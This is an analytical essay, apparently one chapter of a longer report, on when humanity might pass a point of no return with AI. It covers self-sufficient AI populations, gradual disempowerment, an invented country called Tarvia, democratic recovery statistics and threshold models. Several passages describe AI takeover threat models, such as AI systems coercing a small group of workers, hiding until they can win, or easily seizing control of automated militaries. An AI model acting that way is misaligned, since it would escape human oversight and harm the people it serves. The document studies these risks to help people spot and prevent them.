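Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they argue about why their estimates differ so much.

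Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Lee doubts that today's models can handle objects nearly as well as a human hand, and a robot that needs repairs every few days can't replace a human body, which works for decades. He expects that even after someone builds a good prototype, producing the hundred million or billion cheap, durable robots needed would take 10 to 20 years.

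Cotra suspects humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. She also thinks very intelligent systems might skip humanoids and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

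The number of robots needed makes a large difference. Suppose that factories build 10,000 this year and double their output every year. After n years, they have built

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

robots. Cotra speaks of needing millions of bodies, and on this schedule the total passes five million in the ninth year. It passes Lee's lower figure of a hundred million only in the fourteenth. These totals assume that the robots last. If each one works for only a year, the number in service is just the latest year's output, and reaching a hundred million takes until the fifteenth year. Even then, yearly doubling gets there much sooner than Lee's 50 years, so his forecast depends mainly on how long it takes to get a robot worth mass-producing.

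They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on many of those tasks, since chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She adds that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be so large, because he suspects chip factories have already automated most of their routine work.

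Lee's examples are good evidence about how fast people deploy robots, but weaker evidence about how fast deployment would be if AI systems did the engineering. Cotra's forecast assumes large gains in intelligence and fast automation of physical work at the same time, and a delay in either would make her date later.

### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. One depends on how many people an AI population still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how this number falls, because once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, an AI system could manage with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

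Lee doesn't expect the number to fall that low soon. Robots might do 99% of a job, but somebody still has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the rest, and there are jobs like that all over the world. However, he thinks an AI could theoretically make all of a society's important decisions a decade or more before robots could replace the society's workers. The workers, probably tens of millions of them, would wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces, though he hopes they would refuse.

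That hope suggests a form of resistance missing from the table above. As long as AI systems need tens of millions of workers, people can stop them without weapons by refusing to work. The workers would have to act together, which would be hard if the same systems ran the news and paid the wages. If the systems needed only a thousand workers, they could probably find enough willing people.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later defined three stages of automation by what would happen if the people in an industry disappeared. At "adequacy", AI systems could only just keep the work going. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the work would speed up without people. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The production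 of AI, from mines to chip factories and power plants, would reach these stages later.

Cotra expects every country to depend on an automated military by the time AI production reaches supremacy, and she thinks taking over the world would then be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to. Supremacy is therefore the latest plausible date for the point of no return. The start of self-sufficiency is harder to observe, because no company would hand its work over to AI systems that could barely do it.

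## Finding the point when people lose influence gradually

Governments and employers depend on people, so they have to take some account of them, most obviously when workers threaten to strike. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, first released that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI could end this dependence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

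People control institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them. A company has to attract workers and customers. Cultures depend on people's attention and effort, so beliefs that ruin their followers usually have trouble lasting.

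In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI weakens this influence in the economy, the state and culture. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business. As wages shrink, the state collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. It can also use AI for administration, policing and war, so it needs fewer people to cooperate. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch.

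Each change makes the others harder to undo. Voters might normally use the state to correct the economy, but a state that depends on taxes from AI companies will hesitate to restrict them. Those companies can also pay for lobbying and media. People who get their news and friendship from AI systems may not want restrictions.

Nobody has to intend this result. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects it to happen by default, even if developers "solve alignment" in the sense that each AI system does what its user wants, because people would voluntarily give AI more and more power.

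*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar chain inside government. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer use, they can't contest decisions without those skills, and the loss becomes irreversible. The weakest step is from losing skills to being unable to contest decisions. Citizens who couldn't run a tax office can still tell when it overcharges them, and they can vote against whoever is responsible.

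Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may keep getting richer, but their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or take any real part in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to "cattle in an industrial farm". People could pass the point of no return during relative disempowerment, while life is still comfortable.

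Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual change could lead to "a permanent disempowerment of humanity and an irrecoverable loss of potential". They give no figure for how much influence people can lose before they can't regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a scale for human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but a score describes only one moment, so it can't show whether people could recover lost influence.

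A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose out. The commenter thought it unlikely that nobody, not even a corrupt politician, would become enormously rich and able to choose what to consume, but admitted that this position was far from airtight. If it is right, a few owners would keep a great deal of influence while everyone else lost theirs, and the public would pass a point of no return that the owners had not.

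### One country loses four levers

Tarvia is an invented country with free elections. In 2030, its people have four ways to push back against their government or the companies that run the country's AI systems: striking, refusing to pay taxes, voting, and running essential services without AI.

Strikes lose their force first. In 2030 people do 90% of the work, and a general strike brings the country to a halt. By 2035 they do 30%, and AI systems can cover much of that at short notice. Nurses still win pay rises, but few others do.

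The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages and household spending then falls from three-quarters in 2030 to a fifth by 2038. Ministers who used to worry about a taxpayers' revolt now worry that an AI company will move its data centers abroad.

After 2040, Tarvia no longer has enough experienced officials to run its hospitals, pensions and police without AI. Older officials retire, and departments see no reason to train replacements for work that AI does better, so this happens without anyone deciding that it should.

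Elections stay free and governments still change. But in January 2055, the contracts for the AI systems that manage the budget and the police come up for renewal, and the suppliers offer only permanent contracts that later parliaments cannot cancel. Parliament has no staff who could do the work instead, so it accepts. After that, no election can change who controls the budget or the police.

The first three losses are reversible while elections work. A government with a majority could reserve some jobs for people, tax differently and train new officials, though this would make the country poorer. Once elections stop being effective, nothing remains that could restore them. A government that cancelled elections in 2030 would have faced a general strike, unpaid taxes and police officers with relatives among the strikers. By 2055, the state no longer needs anything that protesters could withhold.

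Elections are decisive in Tarvia only because they are the last lever that can restore the others. If Tarvia had lost its elections first, people might have restored them by striking and withholding taxes.

The point of no return still comes before 2055, because voters need time to rebuild what they have lost. Suppose that Tarvia had just enough experienced officials at the start of 2040, and that retirements halve the number every five years. Once the government starts a training program, each official can train one newcomer in two years, so the number doubles every two years. (This ignores retirements during the program.) If the government starts T years after 2040, it has to make up T/5 halvings, which takes 2T/5 years. It must finish by January 2055, when parliament needs an alternative to the contracts:

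T + 2T/5 = 15, so T = 15/1.4 = 10.7 years.

The last chance to start is therefore in September 2050, more than four years before elections lose their effect. The equation has the same form as the pilots' calculation because restoring human government takes longer the later it starts. A party that won a fair election in 2052 by promising to restore it would be too late.

Tarvia's date depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. If each official could train two newcomers at a time, their number would triple every two years and the government could wait until late 2051. If the suppliers agreed to another 15-year contract, the government would gain more than ten years. A real government wouldn't know any of these numbers so precisely, and it might not think to count the officials.

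### When a shock completes the loss

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual path that, unlike Tarvia's, ends in a crisis. The paper contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

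Her example, set in a heavily automated world in 2040, is a "perfect storm" she calls MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets and set off riots. Because people trust neither their governments nor what they see on screen, they can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

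Society could have survived any one of these harms alone, but they amplify one another, so a shock that a healthier society could absorb becomes a catastrophe.

The decisive moment is harder to date here than in Tarvia, where somebody could have worked out the deadline from retirements and contracts. Suppose that hospitals keep enough fuel for 14 days of backup power, and an AI system that manages their costs cuts this to 5. A 10-day blackout that would have been an inconvenience before the cut would now kill patients. If refilling the tanks takes a month, the last chance to prevent those deaths comes a month before the blackout. Hospitals could reverse the cut on any day until then, but nobody would know the deadline because the blackout is unpredictable.

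Kulveit and colleagues' account ends with institutions that work but no longer serve people, while Kasirzadeh's ends with institutions that stop working. Someone watching for the first outcome would ask who makes decisions and who could overturn them, while someone watching for the second would ask how large a shock society could survive.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region became a global emergency. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why people couldn't rebuild afterwards. The pandemic disrupted most of the world's economies, and most of them recovered. Her account is more convincing about how fragility builds up than about why a collapse would be permanent.

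She also doesn't set the critical thresholds, but recommends estimating them by combining risk assessments, historical precedents and expert judgment, and updating the estimates as society changes. Researchers can use mathematical models as well as history to study whether such a threshold exists and how sharp it might be.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed criticism of both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He objects that they include only feedback loops that reinforce the danger. People in these scenarios mostly watch as society moves towards catastrophe. He argues that in reality they would interpret what was happening to them, organize and fight.

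He gives many historical examples of workers resisting new machines. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. One of his current examples is the strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers.

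Jedlička expects people to split into opposing camps. Those whose income or relationships depend on AI would defend it, while those who had lost jobs or autonomy would oppose it. People could also split for psychological reasons, with some becoming attached to AI companions and others resenting systems that told them what to do. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. This makes the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely to arrive everywhere in the same form.

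He calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which fear or hope about approaching superintelligence becomes strong enough to redirect the development of AI, perhaps before superintelligence exists. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it by persuading people to act.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. In her account, citizens do resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it, which weakens democracy further. Her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she treats the point at which correcting forces can no longer contain the damage as an open research question. She and Jedlička therefore disagree more about whether resistance works than about whether it happens. As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues also mention revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

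Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have answered Jedlička publicly. *Memetic Capture* (2026), which predates his paper, offers one possible answer. It argues that people can in principle notice when they lose economic or political power, but not cultural power, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge the loss. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they would experience this as a change of taste. They might never feel that anything was missing, so the protest Jedlička expects would never begin.

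This is a serious possibility, but it is unlikely to hold for a whole society at once. Older generations, religious minorities and foreign critics wouldn't all change their preferences together. The argument also becomes hard to test if complaints and their absence both count as signs of capture.

A Dutch case gives some support to each side. The government used a system called SyRI to flag people as likely to commit welfare fraud, until campaigners sued and a judge stopped it in 2020. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats the campaign as a correction that no mechanism inside an automated system could have made. But it also warns that officials tend to see public criticism as a challenge to their authority and resist it. The campaigners also needed an independent court and a government that obeyed it.

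Jedlička's argument makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible, and it is a reason not to treat a 30-year extension of today's trends as a forecast. But it doesn't establish that resistance would succeed. He allows that a suppressed uprising might strengthen the existing order and even fix a society's path permanently, and he warns against assuming that humanity will stay lucky because it has been so far. A revolt in Tarvia in 2032 would have had leverage from strikes and taxes, but if it had failed, it might also have given the government a reason to automate the police sooner, which would have made the point of no return come earlier.

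### How often countries have turned back

Political history offers evidence on how often people recover power they have lost step by step. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg tracks autocratization, a substantial and sustained decline in a country's democracy. Since the 1990s, this has usually happened gradually, with elected leaders weakening the media and civil society, then other institutions, while keeping up an appearance of legality.

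*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study democratic turnarounds, which it defines as periods in which autocratization is "closely followed by and inherently linked to subsequent democratization". Both changes have to be substantial, and the democratization has to be partly a reaction to the autocratization, for instance because citizens mobilize or a ruler makes a mistake. In Zambia, for example, the government restricted free expression and assembly from 2011, and the opposition organized in response and won the 2021 election.

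They found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of all episodes of autocratization. The version published in 2025, which Jezebel's *Study* quotes, raises the count to 102 and the share to 52%. Of those 102, 70 restored the earlier level of democracy and 22 improved on it. The average turnaround took eight years.

Many of these countries weren't democracies when their episodes began. Episodes in democracies are more relevant to disempowerment because people there had real influence to lose. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a January 2025 briefing by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, counts 99 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them. In 46%, it broke down and then came back.

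The recoveries have become much less durable, though. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines whether countries that returned to democracy after an authoritarian period kept the same level of democracy for at least five years. Most did before 1994. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
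|---|---|
| All episodes of autocratization, 1900–2023 | 52% reversed |
| All episodes in the last 30 years of that period | 73% reversed |
| Episodes that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | 46% reversed after a breakdown |
| Returns to democracy before 1994 | 82% lasted five years |
| Returns to democracy since 1994 | About 10% lasted five years |

The last two rows use a demanding standard, since a country fails if its level of democracy slips, even if it doesn't become a dictatorship again. Even so, the contrast with the 73% is striking. Countries reverse declines in democracy more often than they used to, but they seldom sustain the recovery. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) now cites Zambia as an example of how fragile these recoveries can be.

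Bianchi and colleagues' explanation resembles the problem of Tarvia's missing officials. Autocratic leaders change the laws and put loyal people in courts and ministries, and their successors inherit both. In Poland, the party that lost power in 2023 had filled the constitutional court with its allies, who then obstructed the new government's reforms. New leaders may also want to keep the extra powers. Winning an election is therefore not enough to restore what people had before, and each authoritarian period may make the next recovery less likely.

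In the democratic recoveries that V-Dem studied, people usually stopped the decline within four to six years, about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its previous level after a decline that lasted more than a decade. V-Dem calls reversal after that point "close to impossible".

Ten years isn't a point of no return for democracy, because a country can still democratize later. V-Dem counts only recoveries closely linked to the decline before them. Ghana began to democratize in 1992, 11 years after a coup, but Nord and colleagues don't treat this as a turnaround because the earlier regime was too distant. Ghanaians still gained a more democratic government. The ten-year figure marks when a country can no longer bounce back and has to build democracy more or less anew.

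### Why the precedent may not hold

Almost all reversals of autocratization have happened in states that still needed their people. V-Dem attributes recent recoveries mainly to independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and sustained mass protest, often with pressure from abroad. Protest can frighten a ruler because workers and soldiers may join it. If machines do the work and guard the ruler, even very large protests are much less of a threat.

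Autocrats also take away people's means of influence in a different order from the one in Tarvia. They usually attack the media, the courts and elections first, while the economy and the army still depend on human cooperation. People can withhold that cooperation to win back what they have lost. In a gradual loss of influence to AI, the need for human cooperation may disappear first, leaving elections in place but people with no leverage to enforce the results.

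Oil states are a partial precedent. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens and are less accountable to them, although they disagree about how strong the effect is. But no past government has been able to function without the help of many people. Even rulers with oil revenue need engineers, soldiers and clerks, and some have fallen when those people changed sides.

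Foreign pressure might fail too. A country that abandons democracy usually has democratic neighbors who can support its opposition. If AI has weakened people's influence in most countries at about the same time, fewer governments will have the motive or the independence to help. Jedlička's point about diverging institutions is relevant because a few countries that automated more slowly could preserve the skills and the example.

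The comparison can also be too pessimistic. An autocrat fights to keep power and can jail opponents, whereas Tarvia has no such ruler in its early years. Its courts are independent, its press is free, and a majority could change course at the next election. The worst it would risk is slower growth, so it mainly has to notice the problem and accept that risk. The 46% recovery rate is therefore probably too low for Tarvia in 2035 and far too high for 2056.

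## Testing whether the point is sharp or gradual

In *AI 2027*, people lose control at the end of a single month, whereas Tarvia's citizens lose their levers one after another over 25 years. It is tempting to call the first point of no return sharp and the second gradual. But "sharp" can mean that people's influence falls quickly, that the system they want to steer has a true threshold, or that somebody could name the date. (A threshold here is a level of pressure beyond which a system moves to a new state and doesn't come back when the pressure eases slightly.)

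Control can be lost suddenly without society crossing a threshold. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall them by the end of the afternoon. People can also agree that a loss would be sudden without knowing when it will come, as when everyone expects that a run on a shaky bank would ruin it within a day but nobody can say which day.

### Two ways to lose the same influence

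V(t), as before, is a group's best chance of avoiding the outcome if it starts acting at time t, here in years. Suppose V falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 over 20 years:

V = 0.9 − 0.04t.

Now suppose it falls like this instead:

V = 0.9 / (1 + exp(4(t − 10))).

This second curve is still above 0.88 in year 9 and below 0.02 by year 11.

| Chance that counts as enough | Date on the straight line | Date on the steep curve |
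|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Year 2.5 | Year 9.5 |
| 0.5 | Year 10 | Year 9.9 |
| 0.2 | Year 17.5 | Year 10.3 |

The steep curve falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in about four and a half months, while the straight line takes seven and a half years. Someone who overestimates V by 0.1 would therefore put the 0.5 date two and a half years too late on the straight line, but only about six weeks too late on the steep curve.

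A single date is therefore informative only for the steep curve. For the straight line, the loss of four percentage points with each year of delay is more useful.

However, a forecast can decline gradually even when the forecaster expects a sudden drop. Suppose that a group's chance will drop from 0.9 to 0.1 on a single day, which is equally likely to be any day in the next 20 years. A forecaster who averages over all those days gets V = 0.9 − 0.04t, exactly the straight line above. The difference appears only when someone reassesses the chance later. In year 10, it will be 0.5 if the decline is steady, but either 0.9 or 0.1 if the drop is sudden. Forecasters who predict a slow decline should therefore say whether they expect the group to lose influence gradually or suddenly at an unknown time.

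### A model with a threshold

One reason to expect a cliff is that dependence on AI may reinforce itself. A very simple equation has this property:

dx/dt = p + x − x³.

Here x is a society's dependence on AI, with low dependence around −1 and high around +1, and p is the pressure to adopt AI. The x term pushes a society further towards whichever side it is already on, and the x³ term stops this movement from continuing forever. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured x or p for a real society.

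With no pressure, dependence can rest at either −1 or +1. As pressure p increases, the low resting point moves up to about −0.58, then disappears when p exceeds 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Dependence then climbs to the high state. Lowering p back to 0.38 doesn't reverse this, because dependence returns to the low state only when p falls below about −0.385. Negative pressure means actively pushing AI out, perhaps with bans or heavy taxes. This difference between the paths as pressure rises and falls is called hysteresis.

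Suppose that the pressure p has long been 0.3, so dependence has settled at −0.79. A new generation of AI then raises p to 0.5. People can cut p back to 0.3 at any time, but no lower. With p at 0.3, dependence falls back to −0.79 if it starts below about −0.34 and climbs to 1.13 if it starts above. People can therefore recover only if they cut p before dependence reaches about −0.34.

If one unit of time in the equation is two years, events unfold as follows:

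- In year 0, the pressure crosses the threshold.
- In year 6.4, dependence reaches −0.34 and society passes the point of no return.
- Around year 10, dependence grows fastest, and the change is hard to miss.

Over the first three years, the growth of dependence slows to little more than half its initial rate. An observer could reasonably conclude that dependence was leveling off, but the equilibrium it seems to be approaching no longer exists.

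Stronger action moves the point of no return but not the date on which the pressure crossed the threshold.

| Lowest pressure people can restore | Point of no return |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | Year 5.4 |
| 0.3 | Year 6.4 |
| 0 | Year 8.6 |
| −0.2 | Year 9.3 |
| Below −0.385 | None |

Cutting the pressure to 0 instead of 0.3 gains more than two years. Cutting it further to −0.2 gains only another eight months, because by then dependence is growing quickly.

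If people know how far they can cut the pressure, V drops from 100% to 0% in a single day. If they consider the first four rows equally likely, V falls in four steps of 25 percentage points between years 5.4 and 9.3. The point of no return is then year 5.4 for a group that requires an 80% chance and year 8.6 for one that requires 50%. Even a true threshold can produce a gradual loss of influence when people don't know how far they will be able to cut the pressure.

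### Going over a threshold and coming back

Climate researchers have studied this delay in more detail. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) tested the common assumption that warming past a threshold makes the change beyond it unavoidable. They used simple models of an ice cap, the Amazon forest, the Indian monsoon and the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north.

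They set the threshold for the Atlantic circulation at 4 °C of warming. In one run, warming peaked 1 °C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, and the circulation collapsed. In another, warming peaked 2 °C above the threshold, but the circulation recovered because the overshoot was shorter, with warming settling within 1,150 years.

An approximate rule describes which overshoots are safe. Let χ be the size of the overshoot divided by the distance from the threshold down to the level where warming finally settles. Let τ be the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. The system survives if the time it spends over the threshold is less than

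4τ/√χ.

An overshoot four times as large must therefore end in half the time. The rule assumes that warming rises and falls symmetrically, but its predictions were close to the simulated results for all four systems.

If something similar held for institutions, how long they could stay over a threshold would depend heavily on how quickly they recover from disruption. In an overshoot with χ = 1, a civil service that needs five years to recover from a small disruption could spend 20 years over its threshold, while a market that recovers in three months could spend one year. In the climate models, the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation can stay over their thresholds for centuries, but the monsoon and the forest can do so only for decades or even a few years.

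Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the point of no return for a slow system lies beyond the threshold. The distance between them depends on the system's timescale, how fast people can reverse the warming, and the level at which the warming finally settles. Their models are deliberately simple, and most have only one timescale. The models also treat each system separately, although the collapse of one system might lower the threshold for another.

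The result is easy to misuse. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) quotes study co-author Peter Cox as saying that "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Another scientist, Lade, warns in the same article that readers might think they could wait a century. For AI, too, evidence that society had crossed a threshold would be a poor reason to give up. But an overshoot is safe only if somebody brings the pressure down, and competition between companies and countries might prevent that.

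A system can also collapse without crossing any critical level if conditions change too fast. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) analyzes a model in which grazing animals thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly but die out if it speeds up quickly. When plants grow too tall or dense, the animals graze less, which lets the plants grow even more. Similarly, a society might adapt to a level of automation reached over 40 years but be overwhelmed if it reached the same level in five, and monitoring only the level would miss that danger.

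O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call a combination of a change's size and speed a "point of return" if reversing the change still prevents the collapse, and a "point of no return" if it doesn't. In another of their models, reversing the change sometimes causes a collapse that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI might have the same problem if a government suddenly withdrew it, so the plan should also cover how quickly to withdraw AI.

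### Evidence for a threshold in AI adoption

Two groups have modeled whether reliance on AI has a threshold of this kind. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who choose between working alone and using AI. Working alone builds skill, and relying on AI erodes it. People tend to copy whoever seems to be doing better. The benefit of using AI falls as more people use it, because their work becomes more alike.

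In the simplest version, everyone has roughly average skill, and a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1. As the basic benefit of AI rises, most people keep working alone until it reaches about 0.93, when the population jumps to widespread AI use. The benefit must then fall to about 0.33 before the population jumps back, so restoring the conditions of a few years earlier might not reverse the change.

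The gap shrinks when the model tracks each person's skill. People who keep working alone stay good at it, so AI looks less attractive by comparison, and the two thresholds move to about 0.96 and 0.79. The thresholds disappear if skills adapt roughly three times as fast as people change their way of working. The transition is then smooth, but the population splits into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI. This suggests that a country could make an abrupt transition more gradual by keeping a minority of people in practice at working without AI.

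In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) found a much steeper change. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their full capability as long as AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts. Human capability falls to 59% when AI reaches 85%, and to 16% when AI reaches 90%. Once capability is that low, people recover it very slowly even without AI, because they need some skill to learn more.

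Park and colleagues based the speed of skill loss in their model on real cases, such as a 21% fall in how often doctors found precancerous growths after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies. They say this evidence supports the model's rates but not its threshold, which remains a hypothesis. They also compared the model with average mathematics scores in wealthy countries from 2003 to 2022. It fitted the scores slightly better than a smooth decline did, but statisticians usually consider a margin that small inconclusive.

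Their own estimates make the threshold harder to believe. They use benchmark scores to put GPT-4 at 86% of expert level in March 2023 and a 2025 model at 96%. By that measure, the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago, and nothing like a general collapse of human skill has followed. Either the threshold doesn't exist, or the decline is too slow to be visible yet.

A better test would be to take AI away and see whether people regain their skills. If skill declines gradually, they should recover most of what they lost once they start practicing again, but if they have crossed a threshold, they should stay near the lower level even after the original conditions return. A hospital department or a tax office could try this at little risk. But a department may recover by borrowing skilled people from elsewhere, which a whole country couldn't do, so a good result would be reassuring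 only about small-scale losses.

### A long drain or a single event

The reviewer of Kokotajlo's 2020 post made the strongest case for a continuum. The reviewer argued that pessimists about AI should think most of the loss has already happened, and that it would be surprising, and need explaining, if one identifiable moment mattered far more than the rest. Another commenter wrote that if AI can't be aligned, the point of no return was 1837, because of Charles Babbage's work on computing, but thought it was a mistake to look for a single point.

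*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a loss of human influence that doesn't require "acute jumps" in AI capabilities. But one of the mechanisms it describes could produce a threshold. Companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI more necessary and encourages others to stop investing too. Feedback like this would be the kind of explanation the reviewer asked for.

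Large systems may also change in a series of smaller steps. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note that parts of a system can react to the same change at different times and trigger one another. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) reports that simulations of Greenland's ice sheet have four alternative stable states, including some in which only the north or the south has collapsed. Likewise, a society might lose its tax officials, judges and engineers at separate thresholds. If there were enough of these thresholds, the total loss would look gradual even though each step was abrupt.

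The argument that the point of no return is a single event rests on decisions that nobody can easily undo. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a long conflict over how far apart the rails of a railway track should be. Deploying a misaligned superintelligence or signing Tarvia's permanent contracts could be such a decision. Earlier decisions may strongly influence it, but people can still refuse to make it.

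Both descriptions can fit the same history. Suppose V falls by 3 percentage points a year for ten years, from 90% to 60%, and a deployment decision then cuts it to 10% overnight. A group that requires a 50% chance would place the point of no return on the day of the deployment, while a group that requires 75% would place it at year 5, halfway through the slow decline, when no distinct event occurs.

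| Feature of the scenario | Favors a sharp point | Favors a gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few people controlling one leading system | Many companies and governments |
| Undoing a step | Impossible after a certain act | Possible, at a rising cost |
| Feedback | Each loss makes the next more likely | Skilled minorities or public resistance slow the process |
| Opposition | An AI system that hides until it can win | No one who intends the result |
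| People's means of response | One method that either works or fails | Several methods that weaken at different times |

*AI 2027* has nearly all the features in the middle column. Tarvia mostly has those in the last column, but its permanent contracts give it a firm deadline for training new officials. If its suppliers had offered renewable contracts, each renewal would have been another chance to change course, though at a higher price.

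### A sharp point without a date

Nobody can tell from these features when the point will come. Lohmann doubts that researchers can yet predict large climate transitions, or reliably distinguish them from gradual and reversible changes. When conditions change quickly, one simulation can collapse while another that started out almost the same does not. A system may also linger near a state that has already disappeared, as in the threshold model. That delay can give people a chance to reverse course, but its length is practically impossible to predict.

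Earthquake forecasters can check their methods against past earthquakes, but Lohmann points out that nobody can do this for human-caused climate transitions, because none has happened yet. The same is true of AI takeover. Jedlička adds that revolutions and coups often surprise even the people who take part in them, so the timing of the social reaction to AI may be no easier to predict than the timing of AI itself.

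## Recognizing the point in time to act

Nobody can forecast the date of the point of no return, so people who want to act before it have to look for warning signs. Researchers have proposed dozens, but nobody knows how long before the point any of them would appear.

### Why nobody can see the point pass

V, a group's best chance of avoiding the outcome, depends mostly on plans that people never carry out. Suppose a government shuts down an AI system in 2031 and no takeover follows. People can't tell whether the shutdown prevented a takeover or there was never any danger. If the government instead does nothing and loses control in 2035, people learn that doing nothing failed, but not whether a shutdown in 2031 or 2034 would have worked.

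People can still test some of the plans that V depends on. An operator that expects to disconnect a data center within an hour can try it, and a tax office can work for a week without AI. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A failed drill is strong evidence that an option is gone, since a real emergency would probably be harder. A successful drill is weaker evidence that the option remains, because the staff knew it was coming and no AI system had a reason to resist.

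### Watching AI or watching people

Some warning signs show that AI is becoming more capable, such as higher test scores or the ability to finish longer tasks. Others show that people are losing the means to respond, for example because nobody has clear authority to order a shutdown or staff no longer notice an AI system's mistakes.

Suppose two countries use the same AI system to run their power grids. In one, engineers practice manual operation twice a year and a named official can order the AI shut down. In the other, the engineers who knew how to run the grid manually have retired and three ministries dispute who is in charge. The AI is equally capable in both countries, but only the first could easily do without it.

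The point of no return depends on what people can still do, so signs of change in their options matter more for dating it than signs of change in AI capability. More capable AI brings the point closer only if it weakens those options, and it might strengthen some of them, for instance by helping people find flaws in other AI systems.

These signs must concern what people can do in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so a law that gives a minister the final decision is poor evidence that the minister makes it. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that as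 AI agents prove useful, their operators check the work less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up.

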